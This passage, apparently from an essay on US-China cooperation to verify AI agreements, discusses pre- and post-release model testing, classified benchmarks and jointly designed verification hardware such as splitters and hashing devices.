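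Dong does not speak for the Chinese government, and the article leaves out the difficult questions of military data centres and who would employ the inspectors. It mostly covers testing models before and after release, which may be the hardest area for joint design. The US government classifies its benchmark for cyber abilities, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for biological or nuclear dangers can expose sensitive information to a partner. But engineers from the two countries could work together on a splitter, a hashing device or the rules for a random sample without either side revealing classified information.
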